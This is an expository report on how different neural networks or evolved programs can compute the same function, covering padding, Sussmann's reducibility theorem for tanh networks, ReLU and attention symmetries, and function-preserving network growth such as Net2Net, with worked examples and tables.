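# Many neural networks for one function, and complexity penalties as a way to choose among them

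## What does it mean for two networks to compute the same function?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph into a score for "cat". Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples. Two networks can return the same output for every input even if these numbers differ or one network has more parts than the other. Different pieces of code can also give the same result, as x + 1 and (x + 1) − 0 do. This redundancy becomes a problem when an automatic search has to choose one network or program. If the search scores candidates only by their outputs, a small one and a bloated one that behave identically get the same score.

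### Neurons, parameters and architecture

The basic part of a network is the neuron. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define it as a function that multiplies each input by a number called its weight, adds up the products and one more number called the bias, and then applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the total. A neuron with a single input x, weight b, bias c and activation function s computes s(bx + c).

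The activation function's graph has to bend somewhere, because any combination of straight-line functions is again a straight line. This report repeatedly uses two activation functions. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its graph has a single sharp corner. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ), has a smooth S-shaped graph that rises from −1 to 1.

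Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. A network's architecture consists of its layers, neurons, connections and activation functions, but not the values of its weights and biases, which are its parameters.

Much of the exact theory concerns networks with one hidden layer. With one input, one output and h hidden neurons, such a network computes

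f(x) = d + a₁·s(b₁x + c₁) + a₂·s(b₂x + c₂) + … + aₕ·s(bₕx + cₕ).

*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) uses this formula with tanh for s. For hidden neuron i, bᵢ is the incoming weight, cᵢ is the bias, and aᵢ is the outgoing weight, which multiplies the neuron's result. The output bias is d. Each hidden neuron has three parameters, so the whole network has 3h + 1, including d. With several inputs, bᵢ becomes a list of weights, one for each input.

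A very small case will serve as the running example. The absolute value of x satisfies

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

a decomposition that Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, mention in passing. For x = 3 the two terms are 3 and 0; for x = −3 they are 0 and 3. In the notation of the formula this is a network of two hidden neurons with outgoing weights 1 and 1, incoming weights 1 and −1, and all biases zero. One neuron draws the right arm of the V and the other draws the left arm.

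Other parameters give the same function. For example, the network 5·ReLU(x/5) + ReLU(−x) also computes |x|, because dividing by five before the ReLU and multiplying by five after it cancel out. Another way to get the same function is padding, which means adding parts that don't change what the network computes. The simplest case is adding a third neuron with outgoing weight zero.

So a function does not have a width or depth of its own. Right after defining a network, Petersen and Zech explain that when they say a network function has some property, they mean only that at least one construction with that property exists. Other texts avoid the difficulty by using separate terms. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes the architecture from the "realization", the resulting function, and *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reserves the word "network" for the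 collection of weights and biases.

### Equal everywhere, equal on a domain, equal on the data

In the strictest sense, two networks compute the same function if their outputs are equal on every possible input. Farrugia-Roberts uses this sense to define functional equivalence, calling two parameter settings equivalent if their networks return the same output for every real number x. All the settings of a given architecture that produce one function form that function's equivalence class. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls this set a "fiber" of the map from parameter settings to the functions they produce.

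Networks with different architectures can also compute the same function, as *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) points out. For example, the two-neuron network for |x| and its padded three-neuron version are equivalent. Lossless compression depends on this kind of equivalence. In *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) calls a parameter setting losslessly compressible when a network with fewer hidden neurons computes the identical function.

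In a weaker sense, two networks compute the same function if their outputs are equal on a bounded domain, that is, on a limited range of inputs. For example, the single neuron ReLU(x) equals |x| everywhere on the interval from 0 to 10, but the two differ for negative x. Whether they count as the same function depends on whether negative inputs can occur. Restricting the domain is often reasonable, since inputs such as pixel brightness have a minimum and a maximum. *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* includes the domain in the definition of a realization, so it is always clear on which inputs two networks are being compared.

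The weakest of the three meanings asks for equality on the training data only, a finite list of inputs. It is far weaker than it may look. Consider a network with five hidden neurons:

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 400·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 800·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 400·ReLU(x − 0.75).

The last three terms add up to a narrow spike. Their sum is zero for x below 0.25, rises to 100 at x = 0.5, returns to zero at 0.75 and stays zero beyond that because the terms cancel. If the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, then g and |x| agree on all three.

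| Input x | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | ReLU(x) alone | g(x), with the spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Larger coefficients would make the spike arbitrarily tall. More data helps only if some of it falls in the gap. Since g matches |x| at every whole number, even a million training examples at whole numbers would not reveal the difference.

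Two networks that agree on every input agree on any domain, and therefore on any data drawn from it. The reverse implications need extra conditions. If two one-hidden-layer tanh networks agree on an interval, however short, they agree on the whole line, because tanh is analytic and analytic functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere. A function is analytic if a power series describes it around each point. The same is not true of ReLU networks. For example, |x| and ReLU(x) agree from 0 to 10 but differ at every negative input. What an observer can learn about a ReLU network depends largely on the corners in its graph, and the only corner of |x| is at zero, on the edge of that interval.

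Bona-Pellissier and colleagues nevertheless found a condition under which two deep ReLU networks with the same architecture must agree on all inputs if they agree on a suitable set of them. Agreement on that set then implies that their parameters match, up to a reordering of neurons and a positive rescaling like the factor of five above. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, also require equality only on a bounded open domain when they study how many parameter settings can give the same function.

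Engineers who want to replace a large network with a smaller, faster one usually require less than full equality. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that two image classifiers will almost never assign the same label to every possible image, and that most possible images are meaningless noise. Its more practical specification requires the same label only on images that resemble those in a chosen finite set. Two classifiers can meet this specification and still compute different scores, since one that gives "cat" a score of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.6 can produce the same label.

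Claims that trained networks have learned "the same function" are often weaker still, meaning only that the networks approximately agree on a sample of inputs. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared 50 trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, by counting how often their predictions matched on a test set. Pairs agreed on 99.2% of the predictions on average, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8%, though the weights differed widely. The study concludes that all the models effectively compute one function. This is a fair reading, since the few disagreements looked like small independent errors and did not sort the models into separate groups. But an average pair still differs on about one test input in 125, and by the strict definition the 50 networks compute 50 different functions.

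### Why a measure of error cannot choose among equivalent networks

Training starts from a sample of inputs x₁, …, xₘ with target outputs y₁, …, yₘ, and looks for parameters that make a cost function small. In its plainest form the cost is the average error,

C = (1/m) · [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₘ), yₘ)],

where L measures how far an output lies from its target, for example by the squared difference. The usual method is gradient descent. At each step a computer works out how the cost would respond to a slight change in each parameter, and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the cost.

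In the running example, the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, with targets 1, 0 and 1. The network is ReLU(x) + p·ReLU(−x), where only the outgoing weight p can change. The outputs at 0 and 1 are already right. At −1 the output is p, so the average squared error is (1 − p)²/3. At p = 0 the error is 1/3 and its slope is −2/3, so raising p lowers the error. Subtracting 0.3 times the slope from p gives p = 0.2 and reduces the error to about 0.21. Repeated steps bring p towards 1 and the network towards |x|.

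Let the incoming weight of the second neuron vary as well, so that the neuron becomes p·ReLU(−qx) with p and q positive. Its output at x = −1 is pq, and the loss is (1 − pq)²/3. This is zero for p = 1 and q = 1, for p = 2 and q = 0.5, and for p = 10 and q = 0.1. The parameter settings with zero loss form the curve pq = 1, and every point on it gives the function |x|. Gradient descent will end up near some point on this curve, but which one depends on where it started and on the step size.

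The average error depends on the parameters only through the outputs f(xᵢ), so two networks with the same outputs on every example have the same loss. Zhao and colleagues state that any transformation of the parameters that preserves the function also preserves the loss. The converse is false, since a network whose output is 0.1 too high on every example has the same squared error as one whose output is 0.1 too low.

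New data can distinguish networks that agree only on the training sample. The spiked network g also has zero cost on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, but a single new example at x = 0.5 would reveal an error of 100. The purpose of training is good performance on new inputs, and Petersen and Zech use "overfitting" for the failure in which a network fits its sample well but does much worse elsewhere. If two networks are equal on every input, however, no example can separate them, and neither could complete knowledge of the distribution from which the examples come. Any preference between them has to come from a part of the cost other than the error, such as a complexity term, which grows with the size or information content of the solution.

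### Genetic programming

The same kind of redundancy appears in genetic programming, a method that searches for computer programs by imitating natural selection. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* explains that it extends the genetic algorithm, an older technique whose candidate solutions are fixed-length character strings. In genetic programming, the candidates are programs represented as expression trees, with operations such as + or max at the branching points and variables and constants at the leaves. For example, the absolute value of x could be written as max(x, 0 − x), a tree with max at the root, the leaf x on one side and a subtraction tree on the other.

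A run begins with a population of random program trees. The computer executes each program on a set of test inputs and assigns it a fitness, often based on the total error. Selection then favours the fitter programs as parents. In tournament selection, a common method, the system draws a few programs at random and takes the best of them. Crossover makes a child by copying one parent and replacing a random subtree in the copy with a random subtree from the other parent. Mutation replaces a random subtree with a newly generated one. Crossover typically produces about 90% of the offspring and mutation about 1%, while most of the rest are plain copies. The cycle repeats until a program is good enough or the run reaches its generation limit.

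Suppose the target is x² + x + 1, and fitness is the sum of the absolute errors at 21 evenly spaced points from −1 to 1, so lower is better. A random population might contain 1 + x·x, with an error of 11.0, and (x + 1) − 0, with an error of 7.7. If crossover replaces one x in the first program's product with the subtree x + 1 from the second, the child is 1 + (x + 1)·x, which equals the target exactly. The "− 0" in the second parent had no effect on its fitness. The child has seven nodes, while its first parent had five. Gradient descent normally doesn't change a network's architecture, but each crossover can change a program's length, and a fitness that measures only error does not penalize extra nodes. Over many generations, evolved programs tend to grow without a matching improvement in fitness, which is called bloat.

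## How can neurons be added without changing the function?

Neural networks, like evolved programs, can grow without getting any better. If a finite network can compute a function, Farrugia-Roberts calls the smallest number of hidden neurons needed the rank. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the rank of |x| is two. One neuron is not enough, because the graph of a single ReLU neuron plus an output bias is always flat on at least one side, and |x| is flat on neither.

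Adding a neuron with outgoing weight zero turns a network with h hidden neurons into an equivalent one with h + 1, and this step can be repeated indefinitely. So |x| can be computed by networks of every size from two hidden neurons up. Padding a network also tends to leave some of the new weights free to take any value, so infinitely many parameter settings of the same size compute the same function.

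### Four ways to pad a layer

Each network below computes |x| with more than the two neurons needed. The last column gives the number of parameters that can vary independently without changing the function, excluding the rescaling of individual neurons that ReLU always permits.

| Padding | Example | Neurons added | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero outgoing weight | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 0·ReLU(5x − 2) | 1 | 2 |
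| Zero incoming weight | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 4·ReLU(0·x + 2) − 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Split neuron | 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 | 1 |
| Cancelling pair | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 7·ReLU(2x + 1) − 7·ReLU(2x + 1) | 2 | 3 |

A neuron with zero outgoing weight does not affect the network's output, so its incoming weight and bias, here 5 and −2, could be any two numbers. With D inputs, the neuron would have D incoming weights and a bias, and all D + 1 of them could take any value.

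A neuron with zero incoming weight outputs the same number for every x. In the example, that number is ReLU(2) = 2, the outgoing weight of 4 scales it to 8, and an output bias of −8 cancels it. The neuron's bias and outgoing weight can take any values, as long as the output bias cancels the constant they produce.

Splitting replaces a neuron with copies that have the same incoming weight and bias, and whose outgoing weights add up to the original one. Each copy's share of the original weight can be negative, so shares of 3 and −2 work as well as 0.5 and 0.5. With k copies, k − 1 of the outgoing weights can be chosen freely, and the required total determines the last one. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, from 1993, shows that a network's outputs don't always determine its weights, using an example of this kind in which the outputs depend on two of the weights only through their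 sum.

In a cancelling group, the neurons again share their incoming weight and bias, but their outgoing weights add up to zero. Such a group is harder to spot than a neuron with zero outgoing weight. At x = 3, one neuron of the pair contributes 49 and the other −49, so deleting them one at a time would make both seem important. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) treat the neuron with zero outgoing weight as a cancelling group of one. They count a larger group as a single unit only if no smaller part of it already cancels. A group of k neurons with one input has k + 1 free parameters: the shared incoming weight, the shared bias and all but one of the outgoing weights.

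These operations work in any layer of a deeper network. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, define splitting, zero outgoing weights and neurons that always return zero for networks with any number of layers. They note that a small network fits into a larger architecture in many ways, whereas the polynomial x² + 1 fits into the family of cubic polynomials in only one way, with 0 as the coefficient of x³.

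*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) counts these ways for networks without biases, when one neuron is added to a smallest network of three. The equivalent parameter settings form 60 flat pieces, each of them infinite. In 24 pieces, one neuron has a zero outgoing weight, and there is one piece for each of the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 orders of the three useful neurons and the idle one. In the other 36, one of the three neurons has a copy, with 12 possible orders for each choice of neuron. The pieces also touch. If the idle neuron has the same incoming weights as a useful one, the two also form a split with shares of 0 and 1, and from there the shares can shift gradually.

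### Two ReLU neurons that form a straight line

ReLU networks allow another kind of padding that is easier to miss:

|x| = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 1.

This network has three hidden neurons, one more than necessary, but it has no zero weights and no neuron is a copy of another. Its graph could bend only at −1 and 0, so testing one point in each of the three intervals they separate is a fair check.

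| x | 2·ReLU(x) | −ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(−x − 1) | Output bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | −4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

This works because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. To the right of −1, the term −ReLU(x + 1) has slope −1 and the other neuron returns zero. To the left of −1, −ReLU(x + 1) is zero and the other neuron's term has slope −1. The kinks at −1 therefore cancel, and the pair adds up to the straight line −(x + 1). Adding the output bias of 1 gives −x, and 2·ReLU(x) − x is |x|.

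The invisible kink can be anywhere on the axis. For any number t, the network 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + t) + ReLU(−x − t) + t also computes |x|. At t = 0, it is an ordinary split of the right arm into shares of 2 and −1. As t moves away from zero, the kinks of ReLU(x + t) and ReLU(−x − t) move along the axis together.

Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, call this a "covert symmetry" and explain which activation functions have it. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, the sum of a straight line and an even function, which has the same value at z and −z. When two neurons receive z and −z and have opposite outgoing weights, the even parts cancel and the line remains. The same holds for softplus, GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of ReLU. The logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, has a different version of the symmetry. Its values at z and −z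 add up to 1, so two neurons that receive z and −z and have equal outgoing weights produce a constant, which the output bias can absorb.

Adding a pair of neurons that forms a line changes the function unless something else in the network cancels that line. Theiss and colleagues give an example with six neurons in three pairs, with kinks at −1, 0 and 1. The pairs compute −(x + 1), 2x and −(x − 1), which add up to zero. All six neurons can therefore be added to any ReLU network with one input without changing its function, but then removing only one of the pairs would add a sloping line to the function.

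### Adding a whole layer

Padding can make a network deeper as well as wider. In the two-neuron network for |x|, the hidden neurons return ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). A second hidden layer can apply ReLU to each of these values separately and pass the results to the output. This leaves both values unchanged because neither is ever negative. For x = −3, both layers return 0 and 3, and the output is their sum, 3. Any number of such layers can be added, so the networks that compute a function have no maximum depth either. None of the new parameters can be chosen freely in this construction, because every new weight has to be 0 or 1 and every new bias has to be 0.

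An added ReLU layer can pass on the previous ReLU layer's outputs unchanged because ReLU(ReLU(z)) = ReLU(z). *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) notes that the logistic sigmoid and tanh lack this property. For example, tanh(1) is about 0.76, and applying tanh again gives about 0.64. A tanh layer can only pass values through approximately. If it multiplies its input by 0.01 before the tanh and multiplies the result by 100, an input of 1 comes out as 0.99997.

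Many modern networks, including transformers, avoid the problem because their layers come in blocks that add something to their input instead of replacing it. Given an input x, such a block outputs x + B(x), where B is the block's own calculation. If the last weights inside B are all zero, B(x) is zero and the block returns x exactly, whatever the activation function. The earlier weights in the block can then take any values without changing the output.

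### When is a tanh network reducible?

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Héctor Sussmann worked out in 1992 exactly which networks contain padding. A network is reducible if its outgoing weights aᵢ, incoming weights bᵢ and biases cᵢ meet at least one of four conditions:

1. aᵢ = 0 for some neuron i.
2. bᵢ = 0 for some neuron i.
3. bᵢ = bⱼ and cᵢ = cⱼ for two different neurons i and j.
4. bᵢ = −bⱼ and cᵢ = −cⱼ for two different neurons i and j.

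Each condition lets us remove a neuron. If aᵢ = 0, we can remove the neuron without changing anything else. If bᵢ = 0, we must first add the constant aᵢ·tanh(cᵢ) to the output bias. Two neurons that meet condition 3 can be merged into one whose outgoing weight is the sum of theirs. Under condition 4, the merged neuron's outgoing weight is the difference of theirs, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

So any network that meets one of the conditions has a smaller equivalent. Sussmann also proved the much less obvious converse, that if none of the conditions holds, no tanh network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. For example, if a network with twelve hidden neurons meets none of the conditions, no network with eleven can match it, whatever its weights.

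Consider the network

2·tanh(x + 1) + 3·tanh(x + 1) + 4·tanh(−x − 1) + 6·tanh(0·x + 2) + 0·tanh(5x − 3).

The two copies merge into 5·tanh(x + 1). The third neuron has the opposite incoming weight and bias, so its outgoing weight of 4 subtracts 4·tanh(x + 1), leaving tanh(x + 1). The fourth contributes a constant of about 5.78, and the last contributes nothing. The five neurons therefore reduce to one neuron plus an output bias. If the third neuron's outgoing weight were 5 instead of 4, the merged weight would be zero and the network would compute a constant, which needs no hidden neurons.

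Farrugia-Roberts's algorithm first removes neurons with zero incoming weight, then merges the rest in groups, and finally discards groups whose outgoing weights sum to zero. Discarding comes last because merging can produce new zeros. The resulting network always has the smallest possible size. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of neurons, since the main work is sorting them to put equal ones side by side. With several inputs, the same method compares lists of incoming weights.

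The conditions do not carry over unchanged to ReLU. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. Its incoming weights are 1 and −1 and both biases are zero, so it satisfies condition 4, but no smaller ReLU network computes |x|. The two neurons cannot be merged because ReLU(−z) is not a multiple of ReLU(z).

All four conditions require exact equality, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy none of them, with probability 1. But training does not draw parameters at random, and it may bring a network close to a reducible one, for example with two incoming weights of 1.000 and 1.001. Exact padding in a tanh layer is easy to find, but finding all the near-padding can be very hard. Farrugia-Roberts also studied how small a network could become if each parameter could first shift by up to a small fixed amount. Deciding whether the network can reach a given size is NP-complete,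 so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

### Neurons that can be switched off

A neuron contributes nothing to a network if its outgoing weight is zero, a separate switch disables it, or its activation function returns zero on every input that occurs.

Explicit switches are common in neuroevolution, the use of evolutionary search to design neural networks. In the promoter-based genetic algorithm, which Francisco Bellas and Richard Duro introduced in 2002, the genome has a section for each neuron. The section holds the neuron's incoming weights and begins with a promoter gene that determines whether the neuron appears in the finished network. When a neuron is off, its weights stay in the genome and pass to offspring, but they do not affect performance, so selection cannot act on them directly. A later mutation of the promoter can restore the whole neuron at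 once. Bellas and Duro developed the method for robots that learn a model of their surroundings while they operate, where something learned earlier may become useful again.

NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, has an on/off marker for each connection instead. To add a neuron, a mutation disables an existing connection and routes its signal through the new neuron. The new incoming connection has weight 1, and the new outgoing connection has the old weight. These weights keep the change to the function small, but the signal now passes through an extra activation function, so the mutation is not padding in the strict sense. The disabled connection's gene stays in the genome and may be enabled again in a descendant. While disabled, it has no effect on the function, much like the introns of genetic programming.

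The third case depends on the inputs. Suppose that x always lies between −10 and 10. Then |x| + 50·ReLU(x − 12) equals |x| on the whole domain, because x − 12 is never positive there. The outgoing weight of 50 could be any number. The incoming weight b and bias c can also vary, as long as c is no greater than −10·|b|. The neuron therefore has three parameters that can vary, one more than a neuron whose outgoing weight must stay at zero.

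These neurons behave differently when an input falls outside the domain. At x = 13 the inactive ReLU neuron returns 1, and the network outputs 63 instead of 13. Neurons with zero outgoing weight or a disabled gene, exact copies, cancelling groups and constant neurons leave the output unchanged for every input. Farrugia-Roberts cites a 2020 lossless compression method for deep ReLU networks that preserves the function over a chosen input domain. Anyone who uses such a method has to be confident that the domain is wide enough.

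In a deep network, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of the previous layer, so training the earlier layers further can activate an inactive neuron even if the data stay the same.

Martinelli and colleagues call a neuron "offbound" if its kink lies outside the range of its inputs. Such a neuron can still be active. For example, ReLU(x + 12) equals x + 12 everywhere on the domain from −10 to 10. A tanh neuron with a nonzero incoming weight can never be exactly constant on an interval, but it can come very close. On the same domain, tanh(x + 20) stays within five billionths of 1. The researchers describe such neurons in oversized networks that had learned to imitate a smaller one with nearly, but not exactly, zero error.

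### Net2Net and deliberate padding

Engineers also pad trained networks so that they can continue training them at a larger size. Older methods of growing a network usually disturbed its function. Cascade-correlation, from 1990, adds hidden neurons and freezes the existing ones, and the network can perform worse until the new neurons adapt. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) avoided this by starting the larger "student" network with the same function as the trained "teacher".

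Chen and colleagues widen a layer by splitting randomly chosen neurons. They copy each neuron's incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights by the number of copies. Splitting the neuron for the right arm of |x| gives 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Gradient descent changes exact copies in the same way, so they never learn to do different things. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend adding a little noise to the copies, unless the training method already contains randomness that separates them. With the noise, the wider network matches the original only approximately. To deepen a network, they insert layers that pass values through unchanged, so the method works for ReLU but not for the logistic sigmoid.

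They tested both methods on Inception, an image classifier, using the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. For the widening test, the teacher had about 30% as many parameters as the standard network in most of the layers they changed. The widened student reached roughly its final accuracy after 3 million training steps. The same architecture with random initial weights needed about 2 million more steps and ended at the same accuracy. These counts exclude the steps spent training the teacher.

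Chen and colleagues also enlarged a standard Inception network and reached 78.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. They didn't train the enlarged networks from random weights for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the method rather than the extra size.

*Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) credits Network Morphism (2016) with extending the idea to a broader family of changes to a network's structure. *Path-Level Network Transformation for Efficient Architecture Search* (2018) builds on the Net2Net operations in an automated search for better architectures, where a new candidate can start with the function of an earlier one instead of starting from scratch.

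In transformers, widening often means adding attention heads, the components that determine how much each part of the input influences the others. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) copies complete heads and rescales only their outgoing weights. Rescaling the weights inside a head would change how it distributes its attention, not just the size of its output. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026) combines two kinds of padding by starting a new head with a copy of an existing head's internal weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero.

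Some successful methods do not preserve the function. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) notes that stacking, which repeats a trained model's layers on top of each other, changes the output but still works well after further training. In the experiments of *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), growing a model in width caused a smaller immediate loss of accuracy than growing it in depth. An unchanged function is a convenient starting point, but engineers care more about how good the model is after more training. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* examines how a laboratory should choose among several widened models when it can do only a little more training.

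*What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (Lok, 2026) measures how much a padded model gains at the moment of growth by enlarging a transformer from 12 to 48 layers and from 253 million to 857 million parameters. Each of the 36 new layers computes x + g·B(x), where the gate g is a single number that starts at zero. On a test batch, the enlarged model's outputs matched the original's to the limit of the computer's precision.

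The roughly 600 million other new parameters can take any values without affecting the output until training moves the gates away from zero. Lok counted the independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the output and found that the new layers added 36, one for each gate.

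## Is the network unique once the padding is removed?

Even when a network has no redundant neurons, different parameter settings can compute the same function. Reordering the neurons within a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged. In a tanh network, so does flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. In a ReLU network, so does multiplying a neuron's bias and incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. These are the only such changes for tanh networks with one hidden layer and for almost all ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Deeper ReLU networks have further symmetries that mathematicians are still cataloguing.

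### Swaps, sign flips and rescaling

A layer's neurons contribute to a sum, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping two neurons means exchanging their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, which changes the list of parameters but not the function. A layer of h neurons has h! = 1 × 2 × … × h possible orders.

Tanh networks also allow sign flips. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, 2·tanh(3x + 1) equals −2·tanh(−3x − 1). Each neuron can have either set of signs, and h hidden neurons can be ordered in h! ways, so an irreducible network has 2ʰ × h! equivalent settings.

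| Hidden neurons | Orders | Sign choices | Equivalent settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 | 3,715,891,200 |

In a deeper network, each hidden layer has its own swaps and flips, and the counts multiply. Two hidden layers with three neurons each give 48 × 48 = 2,304 settings.

ReLU neurons can be rescaled, although they have no sign flip. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weight and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged. For example, 5·ReLU(x/5) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, just as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) does. Each ReLU neuron therefore adds one free parameter, and the equivalent settings form continuous families instead of separate points. These settings have weights of different sizes, so the choice among them matters once the cost function penalizes large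 weights.

Transformers have a larger continuous symmetry. An attention head turns each token, such as a word, into two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It scores a pair of tokens by multiplying each entry of one token's query by the matching entry of the other's key and adding the products. Doubling the queries and halving the keys leaves every score the same. More generally, as Zhao and colleagues describe in their survey, a matching change to the keys can offset any invertible linear transformation of the queries. With k entries per query, this gives k² free parameters per head, or 4,096 if k is 64. The weights that produce a head's values and those that read out its result have a similar freedom, and swapping whole heads, like swapping neurons, leaves the function unchanged.

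### Sussmann's uniqueness theorem

Sussmann's 1992 paper also proved that if two irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden neurons, and some combination of swaps and sign flips turns one into the other. So a function that needs three tanh neurons has exactly 48 three-neuron settings.

The theorem holds because different tanh neurons are linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero for every x only if all the weights in the sum are zero. This is true of any collection of neurons with nonzero incoming weights in which no two have the same incoming weight and bias up to sign. It remains true if the sum also includes a constant, which must then be zero too.

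Suppose two irreducible networks compute the same function. Their difference is a weighted sum of neurons that is zero everywhere. If a neuron in the first network had no counterpart in the second, meaning a neuron with the same incoming weight and bias up to sign, then by linear independence its outgoing weight would have to be zero, which is impossible in an irreducible network. So every neuron has a counterpart. Their outgoing weights must also match, or the difference would not be zero.

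Complex numbers give a short argument for the independence. Flipping signs makes all incoming weights positive. The denominator of tanh(z) is eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ, which is never zero for real z but is zero at z = iπ/2, where i is the square root of −1. The neuron tanh(bx + c) therefore grows without limit as x approaches −c/b + iπ/(2b), a point that lies closer to the real line when b is larger. If a weighted sum of tanh neurons is zero for all real x, it is also zero at complex x, because tanh is analytic. Near this point for a neuron with the largest b, no other neuron can cancel its growth, because neurons with smaller b stay finite that close to the real line and neurons with the same b but a different c grow without limit at other points. The neuron's weight in the sum must then be zero, and the same argument applies to the next neuron. For example, tanh(2x) grows without limit near x = iπ/4, where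 tanh(x) is finite, so neither function is a multiple of the other.

According to Zhang and Bölcskei's *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), Verner Vlačić and Bölcskei extended the result to deeper networks in 2021, with a proof that covers tanh networks of any architecture. All the symmetries of these networks act within one layer at a time and come from reordering neurons and from the identity behind the sign flip, tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

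### Testing two tanh networks for equivalence

Farrugia-Roberts used Sussmann's theorem to build an algorithm that brings every tanh network with one hidden layer into a standard form. Two networks with the same number of hidden neurons are equivalent exactly when their standard forms are identical. Consider these two:

A(x) = 2·tanh(−x + 1) + 4·tanh(2x + 1) + tanh(−2x − 1) + 0·tanh(7x + 5) + 1

B(x) = −3·tanh(−2x − 1) + 5·tanh(0·x + ln 2) − 0.5·tanh(x − 1) − 1.5·tanh(x − 1) − 2

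The algorithm has three stages:

1. **Reduce.** It removes redundant neurons using the four reducibility conditions, but leaves zeros in their place. In A, the last neuron has no effect, and the third is the mirror image of the second, so the second's outgoing weight becomes 4 − 1 = 3. In B, the second neuron is constant. Since tanh(ln 2) is exactly 0.6, it contributes 3, and the output bias rises from −2 to 1. The last two neurons of B merge into one with outgoing weight −2.
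2. **Fix signs.** It flips every remaining neuron that has a negative incoming weight.
3. **Sort.** It orders the neurons by decreasing incoming weight and breaks ties by decreasing bias.

In the table, each neuron appears as (outgoing weight, incoming weight, bias).

| Stage | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, −1, 1), (4, 2, 1), (1, −2, −1), (0, 7, 5); output bias 1 | (−3, −2, −1), (5, 0, ln 2), (−0.5, 1, −1), (−1.5, 1, −1); output bias −2 |
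| Reduce | (2, −1, 1), (3, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0); output bias 1 | (−3, −2, −1), (0, 0, 0), (−2, 1, −1), (0, 0, 0); output bias 1 |
| Fix signs | (−2, 1, −1), (3, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0); output bias 1 | (3, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0), (−2, 1, −1), (0, 0, 0); output bias 1 |
| Sort | (3, 2, 1), (−2, 1, −1), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0); output bias 1 | (3, 2, 1), (−2, 1, −1), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0); output bias 1 |

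The last rows match, so A and B both compute 3·tanh(2x + 1) − 2·tanh(x − 1) + 1.

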